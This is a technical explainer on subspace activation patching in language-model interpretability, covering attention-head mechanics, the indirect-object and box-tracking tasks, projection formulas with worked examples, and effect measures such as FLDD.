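# Subspace patching: finding what an attention head carries, and how language models store and move object identities

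## Attention heads and whole-head patching

Subspace patching is a technique for finding out what information a part of a language model carries. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that explains a trained network's behaviour through its internal computations. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies only part of an internal vector (a list of numbers) from one run into the other, and checks whether the model's answer changes.

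Much of this work concerns attention heads, which move information from one word of a prompt to another. Suppose a model is given "the apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1" and must name the contents of Box 1. Information about the peach has to reach the position where the model produces its answer. That information could be the word "peach" itself or only a pointer to the second object on the list. Whole-head patching, an older and coarser technique, replaces a head's entire output and is good at finding the heads that take part. Subspace patching tries to separate the signals inside those heads.

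### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the early experiments, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token position separately.

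Heads and MLPs compute something from the vector at a position and add the result to it, rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. The stream itself does no processing. Information that one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

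Since an MLP works within one position, only attention heads can carry anything from "peach" to the end of the prompt.

### One head, step by step

Write x_j for the residual stream at position j, and take a head that is computing its contribution at position i. (Models usually rescale x first, a step that makes no difference to the outline.)

1. The head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies x_j at each position up to i by a matrix W_K to get a key.
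2. The dot product of the query with a key gives that position's attention score. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that add up to one.
3. The head multiplies each x_j by a third matrix, W_V, to get a value vector, and sums the value vectors using the attention weights. The sum is the head activation, z.
4. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps z back to the size of the residual stream. The product W_O z is the head output, and the model adds it to the residual stream at position i.

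If the attention weights at the final position are 0.9 on "peach" and 0.1 on "apple", then z is 0.9 times the value vector of "peach" plus 0.1 times that of "apple". This vector is small, commonly 64 or 128 dimensions according to Elhage and colleagues. It has 64 in GPT-2 Small, where the twelve heads in each layer share 768 dimensions.

A head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what information it takes and in what form it passes it on. z reflects both, so copying z from another run copies their combined result.

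Textbooks often describe stacking the z vectors of all heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this gives the same result as running each head separately and adding the outputs. A researcher can therefore alter one head without changing the others in the same layer.

### How one head feeds another

A head's output is added to the residual stream, where later heads can read it through their query, key or value matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore distinguish three forms of composition. In query composition, the earlier head changes a later head's query, and so which keys it matches. In key composition, the earlier head writes at a position that the later head might attend to, which changes how well that position's key matches the later head's query. In value composition, the earlier head changes the content that the later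 head moves, but not its attention weights. Two heads linked by value composition behave much like a single head that moves information across both steps.

The induction head, which continues repeated text, is a well-known example of key composition. An earlier head copies information about each token onto the token after it. When a word repeats, the induction head attends to the position whose copied information matches that word, and copies the token at that position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines a case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". Earlier heads had copied information about "Aunt" onto the token "Sally", and later heads used it in their keys. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or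 uncle" component from those keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names.

An attention score depends on the residual stream at both the query position, which the head attends from, and the key position, which it might attend to. A change at either position can change where the head attends.

### Subspaces and projection

The residual stream is a sum of many outputs, but a later head can respond to one of them and not the rest because each of its input matrices is sensitive to only some directions. A matrix that turns 768 numbers into 64 discards at least 704 dimensions of its input. As Elhage and colleagues note, heads can therefore write into separate subspaces and have no effect on one another.

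A linear subspace is a line through the origin, a plane through the origin, or the counterpart of these in more dimensions. For example, an activation in two dimensions might be an arrow from the origin to (3, 1), and the subspace a line through the origin at 45 degrees. The perpendicular from the arrow's tip to the line meets it at (2, 2), which is the arrow's projection onto the line. The remainder, (1, −1), is at right angles to the line, and the two pieces add up to the original arrow. A subspace patch here would replace (2, 2) with another activation's projection onto the same line and keep (1, −1).

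The line in this picture runs diagonally, as we should expect in a real model, because nothing forces a signal to sit in one particular coordinate. If we rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reviews a good deal of evidence that models store features as linear subspaces at arbitrary angles. This is still a hypothesis, and subspace patching depends on it being at least roughly true for the signal being studied.

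### Patching a whole head

Whole-head patching is one form of activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites some of a model's internal activations with activations from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching.

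*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure that uses two prompts and three runs. For example, the source prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the base prompt "The Colosseum is in". First, the researcher runs the source prompt, which gives "Paris", and stores the z of one head. Second, they run the base prompt normally, which gives "Rome". Third, they run the base prompt again but replace that head's z with the stored one, and the model recomputes everything downstream of the head. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the head carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. Replacing W_O z instead of z has the same effect, because W_O is fixed.

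The two prompts should differ only in the point under study. A head that contributes only the information that a city name comes next has nearly the same z in both runs, so swapping it changes almost nothing. To search a model, researchers patch each head in turn, which takes 144 patches in GPT-2 Small. Zhang and Nanda averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

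A patched head can influence the answer through many later heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which restricts the effect to one route. The researcher swaps one head's activation, holds every other head at its base-run value, and records the result at a chosen destination, such as a later head's query. The researcher then runs the model again, inserting only that altered query and recomputing what follows, so any change in the answer came by the direct route from the first head to the second.

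### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to analyse how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". John, the repeated name, is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object. The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

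Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) made the largest direct contributions to it. At the final position, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary" and copied the name they attended to into the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads.

The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of four heads in layers 7 and 8, which were found by path patching into the name movers' queries. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) also act at the final position. They attend mainly to the second "John" and lower the name movers' attention to the first "John" through query composition. They get their information through value composition from heads that act at the second "John" and whose output marks the name as repeated. Some of those are induction heads, which depend through key composition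 on heads that copy the previous token.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. That is a good score, but a targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, so the account is incomplete. The circuit is old and GPT-2 Small is tiny compared with current models, but the circuit is still a standard test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

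A patch can leave the answer unchanged even when it targets the relevant information, because other heads can compensate. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, instead takes an unchanged answer to mean that the information lies elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three of the circuit's name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that this was due to how GPT-2 was trained, but Kamath and colleagues found similar compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they froze the attention of the heads they were not altering, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same result.

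The results of patching also depend on the choice of prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and patched every head, they detected only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method they tried. The labels describe what heads do on IOI prompts. Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads they labeled to play only those roles on a broader range of text.

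### The box task

The other recurring task comes from a dataset that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published in 2023. A prompt describes which object is in which box, then ends with an incomplete sentence for the model to finish. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that begins "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1" and continues this way through Box 6. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should supply "peach".

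The dataset also has a harder form, in which the description is followed by instructions to add a new object to a box, remove one, or move one to another box before the question is asked. Tang and colleagues studied this form in CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, all far larger than GPT-2 Small. They too searched for the relevant heads by patching them one at a time.

In both tasks, the model must pick one of several words it has already read, and that word can be specified in two ways. For example, the peach can be identified by the word "peach" or by its position as the second object listed. A prompt pair that changes both the word and the position can't show which of the two a head passes on.

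### Two signals in the same heads

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with the S-inhibition heads. The output of these heads could steer the name movers away from "John" in two ways. It could carry the name, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it stands, or it could carry the position of the first "John", so that they avoid that position whatever name is there. To find out, the researchers built source prompts that changed the name, the position or both, and patched in the output of all four S-inhibition heads from each. The logit differences for the base prompt, with Mary first and John repeated, were as follows.

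| Repeated name in the source prompt | Place of its first mention unchanged | Place swapped |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The heads carry both a place signal and a name signal. Swapping the place lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, and changing the name from John to Mary lowers it by about 2, so the place matters more. Wang and colleagues found that the sum of the two effects fits all six numbers with a mean error of 7% of the baseline.

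If Wang and colleagues had used only the most obvious source prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", they would have changed the repeated name and its place together. That prompt gives the −3.16 in the bottom corner, an almost perfect reversal of the model's preference, but a head that carried only the name or only the place could also produce a reversal. They could tell the two signals apart because they had already guessed what the signals were and could write prompts that varied each one separately. Whole-head patching shows that the S-inhibition heads matter, but it replaces all 64 numbers of a head's activation z at once, so it can't show which part of z carries the name and which part carries the place.

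## Patching part of a head's activation

In the S-inhibition heads, a subspace patch could target the place signal alone. A researcher would look for a direction in z that holds the place of the repeated name, copy only the component along that direction from the source run, and leave the rest, including the name signal, as it was in the base run. Makelov and colleagues trace the idea to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns the subspace by training. The formula for the patch is the same no matter how the researcher finds the subspace.

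### One direction

Let v be a vector of length one that points along the chosen direction. The dot product v·z gives the position of z along that direction as a single number. The patch is

z_patched = z_base + (v·z_source − v·z_base) v

The bracket is the difference between the two runs along v, and the patch moves the base activation along v by that amount. The patched activation then matches the source run along v and the base run in every direction perpendicular to v.

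Here is an example with two numbers instead of 64. Take z_source = (3, 1), z_base = (1, 2) and v = (1, 1)/√2.

1. Along v, the source activation is at (3 + 1)/√2 = 4/√2.
2. The base activation is at (1 + 2)/√2 = 3/√2.
3. The difference is 1/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (0.5, 0.5).
4. Adding this to the base activation gives (1.5, 2.5).

The second number has gone up from 2 to 2.5, even though it is only 1 in the source run. This is correct because the patch copies the sum of the two numbers, which is what the direction v measures here. The sum is now 4, as in the source run, and the difference is still −1, as in the base run.

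Forgetting to scale v to length one is an easy mistake. With v = (1, 1), the formula would give (2, 3), whose sum, 5, matches neither run. The sign of v doesn't matter, because flipping it also changes the sign of the bracket.

### More than one direction

A signal with two values, such as first or second place, can fit on a line. A signal with many values may need more room. Suppose the subspace has k dimensions. Choose k vectors of length one in it, all at right angles to one another (an orthonormal basis), and make them the columns of a matrix V. Then Vᵀz lists the k dot products, VVᵀz is the projection of z onto the subspace, and the patch is

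z_patched = z_base + VVᵀ(z_source − z_base)

Every orthonormal basis of a subspace gives the same VVᵀ, so the patch tests the subspace as a whole. A successful patch is not evidence that any single column of V is meaningful.

If V spans all the dimensions of z, then VVᵀ is the identity matrix and the formula gives z_source, which is whole-head patching. If the subspace contains only the zero vector, then VVᵀ is zero and nothing changes.

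Some papers write the same operation using a rotation. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) rotates both activations so that each subspace becomes a block of coordinates, swaps one block, and rotates the result back. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes patching single neurons as the special case that needs no rotation.

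A patched activation combines parts of two real ones, so it may be a vector that no prompt would produce. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred at the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that some patches will fall outside almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the patched coordinates.

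Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use the same formula in *Whose Effect Is It?* and point out that the patched vector lies on a sphere whose diameter runs from the base activation to the source activation. The patched vector is therefore never further from the base activation than the source activation is.

### Adding up changes and effects

The directions at right angles to a subspace form its orthogonal complement. In the example, the complement of v's line is the line along (1, −1), and patching that line instead changes z_base by (1.5, −1.5). The two changes, (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −1.5), add up to (2, −1), which is z_source − z_base. For every subspace, the changes from patching it and from patching its complement add up to z_source − z_base. Since W_O is a fixed matrix, the resulting changes to the head output also add up to the change from patching the whole activation.

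The effects on the answer of patching a subspace and patching its complement need not add up to the effect of patching both, because the later layers are not linear. Suppose a later head splits its attention between "apple" and "peach", and the attention score of "peach" is 6 lower. Softmax then gives "peach" a weight of about 0.002. If each patch alone raises the relative score of "peach" by 4, each alone raises its weight to 0.12. Patching both raises the weight to 0.88, far more than the two separate effects combined.

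Layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each layer, also mixes the parts. In simplified form, it divides a vector by its size, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a patch changes the 4 to 0, the result is (1, 0), so the first number changes from 0.6 to 1 even though it wasn't patched. This may not matter much in practice, because Makelov and colleagues report that the scaling factor varies little between examples in a trained model, which makes the step approximately linear.

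Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects add up to first order, when the differences between the runs are small enough for the model to respond in proportion. They also show that, for larger differences, the effect of the whole patch exceeds the sum of the separate effects by about aᵀHb. Here a is the change inside the subspace, b is the change in the complement, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's preference between the two answers, taken halfway between the two activations. This second-order term measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other, and it can be negative.

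*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) gives an example of patching whole heads. The task is to complete a three-token pattern. Under the ABA rule, the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. Wessel gave Gemma 2-2B a prompt with no examples and patched in activations from a prompt with ten examples. Seven heads handle the rule, and another nine retrieve the token. Accuracy was as follows:

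| Heads patched | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 7.5% |
| Seven rule heads | 31.0% | 41.5% |
| Nine retrieval heads | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| Both sets | 56.0% | 72.5% |

On ABA, the separate gains add up to 46.5 points, but patching both sets together gains 55. On ABB, the separate gains add up to 69 points, and the joint gain is 65. Some of the difference between the summed and joint gains arises because accuracy changes only when the top answer changes. The two sets' effects also overlap, because the rule heads' output can reach the retrieval heads.

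If a subspace patch produces 60% of the whole-head effect, we can't conclude that the complement carries the other 40%. Patching the complement can even move the answer in the opposite direction, in which case the subspace patch has a larger effect than the whole-head patch. It is better to patch both and report both results. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, did this for a head that copies the chosen option in multiple-choice questions. Patching a three-dimensional subspace recovered much of the correct answer, while patching the complement had little effect.

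### Choosing where to patch

The formula works for any vector in the model, and the choice of vector determines what a successful patch can show.

| Site | What the patch changes first | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Where the head attends from this position | What supplied the signal in the query |
| Key | How much later positions (and this one) attend here through this head | What supplied the signal in the key |
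| Value | What the head takes from this position | Which receiving position matters |
| Head activation, z | What the head brings to this position | Whether the difference came from attention or from values |
| Head output, W_O z | What the head adds to the residual stream here | The same as for z |
| Several heads' z, joined | What these heads bring here together | Which head carries the signal |
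| Residual stream | Everything written here so far | Which head or MLP wrote the signal |

Each site exists at every token position, so a report of a result should also include the position. Zhang and Nanda patched a head's output at all positions at once, whereas Wessel patched each head only at the positions where it performs its role in the task.

A patch on z can't separate attention from content, because z reflects both. Sun and colleagues separated them in their multiple-choice experiments, where a persuasive passage led models to abandon a correct answer. The head with the largest effect in their Llama-3 model was head 24 in layer 17. When they replaced its full output with the output from a run without the passage, the probability of the correct option rose by 47.3 points on average. When they copied only the attention weights from that run and left the value vectors alone, it rose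 by 42.1 points, so most of the effect came from where the head attended.

They also tested a single direction in the keys of such heads. They removed each key's component along the direction, then added a chosen amount of it at one of the four options. Larger amounts made the model choose that option more often. Adding the signal to the values instead had almost no effect, so a researcher who tested only the values would have missed the effect in the keys.

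When several heads share a signal, a researcher can concatenate their z vectors and look for a subspace of the combined vector, which has 256 dimensions for the four S-inhibition heads. A single direction v in this space has one piece per head, and its dot product with z_source − z_base sums over all four heads. The patch moves every head along its own piece of v by that total. A head whose activation is identical in the two runs can therefore still change because of differences in the other three, whereas patching a separate direction in each head would leave it unchanged. If the patch works, the heads carry the signal jointly, but finding out which of them matter takes separate patches.

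The residual stream is the broadest of these sites, since every earlier head and MLP writes to it. Makelov and colleagues patched one direction at the final position after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and could change which of the two names the model preferred. This shows that the place signal is available there, but to find its source they had to examine which components write along the direction, and found the S-inhibition heads. Four heads write the place signal, so patching only one may shift the answer too little to flip it, while a residual-stream patch can replace all four contributions at once.

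Even a residual-stream patch covers only the positions it is applied to. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied two versions of a movie review that differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole residual stream at either word after an early layer moved the answer about half as far as copying it at every position. For two prompts of the same length with matching positions, copying every position after any layer reproduces the source run's answer exactly, because the model computes everything later from those vectors. An exact match therefore doesn't show where in the layer the signal is, but checking for one is a good test of the code.

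None of these choices shows what happens after the patched site. To measure how much of an effect depends on later attention, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated their patches with all later attention weights frozen at their base-run values. The part of the effect that disappeared had depended on the patch changing those weights.

### Heads that share keys and values

In GPT-2 Small, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. In the models Wessel studied, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B each have 32 query heads per layer and 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Gemma 2-2B has 8 query heads and 4 sets.

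Suppose two heads share the value vectors (1, 0) at "apple" and (0, 1) at "peach". The first head puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two words, so its z is (0.9, 0.1). The second puts weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on them, so its z is (0.2, 0.8). Changing the shared value vector at "peach" changes z in both heads, whereas changing the first head's z directly does not affect the second head's z.

Wessel therefore patched z separately for each query head, before W_O. Each query head has its own attention weights, its own z and its own block of the output matrix, so patching its z affects only that head, as in GPT-2 Small. TransformerLens, the software Wessel used, also copies the key and value matrices for each query head. This lets a researcher patch one head's keys or values separately, although in the original model heads in the same group always share those vectors.

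Because the heads in a group add up the same value vectors, a direction in z corresponds to the same combination of value coordinates in all of them. But their W_O blocks differ, so the same change in z can affect the residual stream differently depending on the head.

### The same line before and after W_O

Replacing z has the same effect as replacing W_O z in whole-head patching, but the choice can reverse the result in subspace patching. Suppose that W_O in the earlier example is the matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), which doubles the second number and adds a third that is always zero. The head outputs are then (1, 4, 0) in the base run and (3, 2, 0) in the source run.

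Patching z along (1, 1)/√2 gave (1.5, 2.5), so the head output moves from (1, 4, 0) to (1.5, 5, 0).

If we patch the head output instead, we use the unit vector (1, 2, 0)/√5, because W_O maps the direction (1, 1) to (1, 2, 0). The component along this vector is 7/√5 for the source output and 9/√5 for the base output. The patch therefore adds −2/√5 times the unit vector, which is (−0.4, −0.8, 0), to the base output and gives (0.6, 3.2, 0). The two patches move the output in opposite directions, even though they use the same two runs and corresponding lines.

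This happens because W_O doesn't preserve right angles. The patch in z held the component along (1, −1) fixed. W_O maps that direction to (1, −2, 0), which has a dot product of −3 with (1, 2, 0), so the two aren't orthogonal. An orthogonal projection in head-output space therefore picks up part of the difference that the patch in z left out. In this example, that part is negative and outweighs the rest.

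A patch depends on both the directions it replaces and the directions it keeps. To reproduce the patch in z at the head output, a researcher would have to replace the component along (1, 2, 0) and keep the component along (1, −2, 0). Grant and colleagues' formulation of patching allows this because it uses any invertible linear map in place of a rotation. Most work uses orthogonal projections, which give the same result in z and at the head output for every subspace only if W_O preserves right angles.

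Head-output space also contains vectors that the head can't produce. In the example, every possible output has zero as its third number. Patching along (0, 1, 1)/√2 gives (1, 3, −1), which no z can produce. In GPT-2 Small, a head output has 768 numbers but can vary in at most 64 dimensions, so a direction chosen without regard to W_O will almost certainly have this problem. Statements such as "the place signal is one-dimensional" or "this direction flips the answer" are therefore incomplete unless they specify the site.

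### Patching, steering and erasing

Several related operations also change an activation along a chosen subspace, and researchers sometimes use the same name for different ones. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some researchers also use "activation patching" for ablation, which removes information, or for changes that are closer to steering. The table applies four operations to the earlier example, with z_base = (1, 2) and the line along (1, 1).

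| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the subspace | z_base + VVᵀ(z_source − z_base) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| Add the steering vector s = (2, 2) | z_base + s | (3, 4) |
| Erase the subspace | z_base − VVᵀz_base | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Zero everything outside the subspace | VVᵀz_base | (1.5, 1.5) |

The steering vector (2, 2) is the source activation's projection onto the line. Steering adds this vector to the base activation's projection, (1.5, 1.5), whereas a patch replaces that projection with (2, 2). If the base and source activations have the same projection onto the subspace, a patch does nothing, but adding the steering vector still changes the activation.

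Steering also requires choosing a strength, whereas in patching the two runs determine the size of the patch. Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads over prompts that Gemma 2-2B had answered correctly, summed the averages, and inserted the resulting vector into the residual stream of prompts with no examples. At its natural size, the vector raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to only 2%. At 25 times that size, accuracy reached 86%, and at 100 times it fell to 21.5%. This shows that the model can respond to the vector, but an effect that appears at 25 times the natural size is weaker evidence about what the heads normally do.

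Erasing a subspace sets the projection onto it to zero. Makelov and colleagues do this for a single direction v by computing z − (v·z)v, which is equivalent to patching from a source activation of zero. Erasing tests whether the model needs the information in the subspace, while patching tests whether changing that information changes the answer. Setting a component to zero can also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the signal, for example if activations along that direction normally lie between 5 and 7. In their key experiment, Sun and colleagues combined erasing with steering by removing the existing component and then adding one of a chosen size.

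Zeroing everything outside a subspace is much more drastic. If the subspace is one direction in a 64-dimensional head, zeroing removes the other 63 dimensions, including anything else that later heads use from this one. The model may then fail even if the chosen direction carries the signal. A gentler test is to patch the subspace's complement from the source run and check whether the model keeps the base run's answer. In the example, this gives (2.5, 0.5), which keeps the base run's value along the line and takes everything else from the source.

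## Choosing prompts and measures

A subspace patch has no effect where the two runs agree, so the choice of prompts decides which signals it can find.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how the choice of prompt to patch from affects what patching finds. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that handle landmarks, because only the landmark differs. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds the parts that track the language.

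Both prompts should be ordinary text. Some researchers skip the second prompt and add random noise to the vectors of a prompt's key words, but Zhang and Nanda found signs that this disrupts the model. In the IOI task, the name movers normally attend mainly to the indirect object. When they added noise to the second mention of the subject, the name movers put 0.26 of their attention on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject. Restoring the S-inhibition heads from a normal run then recovered only about half of the logit difference. When they swapped in the other name instead of adding noise, restoring the same heads recovered all of it.

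### Three outcomes from one pair

Here is an invented pair of prompts, a short version of the box task that Tang and colleagues studied:

- Base: "The apple is in Box A, the jar is in Box B. Box B contains the"
- Source: "The pen is in Box B, the cup is in Box A. Box B contains the"

Without a patch, the base run should give "jar" and the source run "pen". Suppose a researcher patches a subspace at the last token, either in one head's z or in the residual stream. The answer depends on what the subspace holds:

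- If the patch moves the identity signal, the model should answer "pen", the object that the source run was about to name.
- If the patch moves the order signal, the model should answer "apple". The source answer is the first object on its list, and the first object in the base prompt is the apple.
- If the patch moves nothing relevant, the model should still answer "jar".

"Apple" is the most informative of these answers because neither run gives it without a patch. The patch can't have produced it by copying the source run's finished answer, so the model must have combined "first object" from the source run with the list in the base prompt.

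Any other answer, including "cup", fits none of the three hypotheses, and the researcher should count it separately. A subspace can also hold both signals, in which case the answer shows only which had more influence. Recording the logits of "pen", "apple" and "jar" after each patch makes a weaker second signal visible.

### Asking about different boxes

This pair of prompts cannot reveal a signal that means "the question is about Box B", because both prompts ask about Box B and the signal is the same in both runs. Patching it would leave the answer as "jar", as would a patch that moves nothing, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the subspace was irrelevant.

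Changing the end of the source prompt to "Box A contains the" exposes this signal. If the patch moves "Box A" into the base run, the model should answer "apple". But the source answer is now the second object on its list, so a moved order signal predicts "jar", the same as no effect. With only two objects in the base prompt, one pair can't separate all the cases. Three objects are enough:

- Base: "The apple is in Box A, the jar is in Box B, the key is in Box C. Box C contains the"
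- Source: "The pen is in Box B, the cup is in Box A, the hat is in Box C. Box A contains the"

| What the patch moves | Original pair | Source asks about Box A | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the object | pen | cup | cup |
| Order of the object | apple | jar | jar |
| Which box the question is about | jar | apple | apple |
| Nothing relevant | jar | jar | key |

In all of these pairs, the source answer doesn't appear in the base prompt. This matters if the model carries a pointer to a particular word instead of the word itself, because a pointer to "cup" would match nothing in the base prompt. To deal with this, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used some pairs where the source answer was also in the base prompt and others where it was absent. They patched the whole residual stream at the last token in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2-2B.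 Just before the layers that retrieve the answer, the patch could make the model give the source answer only if that word was in the base prompt, as expected if the stream held a pointer. One layer later, the model gave the source answer in both cases, so by then the stream held the word itself. So if the model never answers "pen" in the invented experiment, the subspace might still hold a pointer to the pen.

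Even with the three-object pair, the order signal might be either "second object" or "the object around the tenth token". Adding a filler sentence to one prompt would distinguish between the two.

### Swapping the order of two names

In the IOI task, the researcher wants to move the place of the repeated name without changing either name. Makelov and colleagues used pairs like this one:

- Base: "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
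- Source: "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The correct answer to both prompts is "Mary". In the source run, the S-inhibition heads signal the name movers to avoid the first name. In the base prompt the first name is Mary, so a successful patch should make the model answer "John". As with "apple" above, neither run gives this answer without the patch. The name signal is "avoid John" in both runs, so moving it should have no effect.

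To test the name signal instead, the researcher can exchange the two names throughout, which gives the source "Then, John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a book to". The repeated name is still listed second, but it is now Mary. Patching a subspace that holds only the place signal should have a large effect with the order-swapped source and almost none with this one. Patching a subspace that holds only the name signal should show the reverse.

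The two prompts also need matching token positions if the patch covers positions before the last. Makelov and colleagues used only three sentence templates so that the names always fell in the same positions.

### Measuring the effect

For the order-swapped IOI pair, the logit difference is again the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which is now the answer that the patch should produce. A difference of d means that the model assigns "Mary" e^d times the probability of "John", so a difference of 3.5 gives odds of about 33 to 1.

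The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), the main measure that Makelov and colleagues used, expresses the change as a share of the original preference:

FLDD = 1 − (patched logit difference / original logit difference)

An FLDD of 0% means no change. At 100%, the model gives the two names equal probability, and above 100% it gives John a higher probability than Mary. A negative FLDD means that the patch made Mary more likely relative to John.

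Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model's top answer is the one the hypothesis predicts. Each patch counts as a success or a failure, regardless of how close the predicted answer came to ranking first.

FLDD and interchange accuracy can differ a lot. Suppose the original logit difference is 4 on almost every prompt and a patch lowers it by 2. The FLDD on those prompts is 1 − 2/4 = 50%. The odds in favour of "Mary" drop from about 55 to 1 to about 7 to 1, but "Mary" is still the more likely answer. Only the few prompts that started with a difference below 2 can flip, so interchange accuracy is near 0%. The subspace could still be important. If three heads each carried a similar share and their effects added up, patching all three would take the difference to −2 and the model would answer "John".

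Some signals are too weak to flip the answer even when the patch moves all of them. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the name signal in the S-inhibition heads, for example, the logit difference fell by just half. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives a formula for the contributions of the two signals:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as +1 when it matches the base prompt and −1 when it is reversed. The normal difference, with both signals at +1, is 3.30. Reversing only the place signal gives −1.32, an FLDD of 140%, while reversing only the name signal gives 1.32, an FLDD of 60%. A complete patch of the name signal should therefore leave most answers unchanged. If its FLDD were close to 140%, the subspace would probably contain some of the place signal too.

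Zhang and Nanda instead divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs, so 100% means the patch has closed the whole gap. If the base run has a difference of 4 and the source run −4, a patch that brings the difference to 0 scores 50% on their scale but 100% on FLDD. Their scale doesn't work for the order-swapped IOI pair, because the difference in favor of Mary is about the same in both runs, which makes the denominator close to zero.

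### How the measures mislead

A patch can reduce the logit difference by damaging the model. Suppose the logits for Mary and John start at 16 and 12, and a disruptive patch lowers both to 10. The FLDD is 100%, even though the patch contained no information about either name. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the other common measures, but for this reason they recommend also checking each answer separately. If both names have become much less probable, damage is the likely cause. An FLDD well above 100% is harder to explain by damage, because there is no particular reason to expect damage to leave John's logit higher than Mary's.

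The logit difference also ignores every word except the two it compares. On the test prompts Makelov and colleagues used, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name about 99% of the time, but the correct name was its top answer only about 91% of the time. In the box example, a researcher who tracked only "jar" minus "apple" could miss the identity signal completely. If a patch raised the logit for "pen" from 5 to 17 and left "jar" at 15 and "apple" at 11, the model would answer "pen", but the FLDD would be 0%.

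Averaging FLDD across prompts can also mislead when a prompt's original difference is small. If one prompt's difference goes from 0.1 to −0.9, its FLDD is 1,000%, and averaging it with 99 prompts that don't change gives 10%. Dividing the average patched difference by the average original difference avoids this. An average FLDD of 100% is ambiguous too, because the patch might have removed the preference on every prompt, or completely reversed it on half of them and left the rest unchanged.

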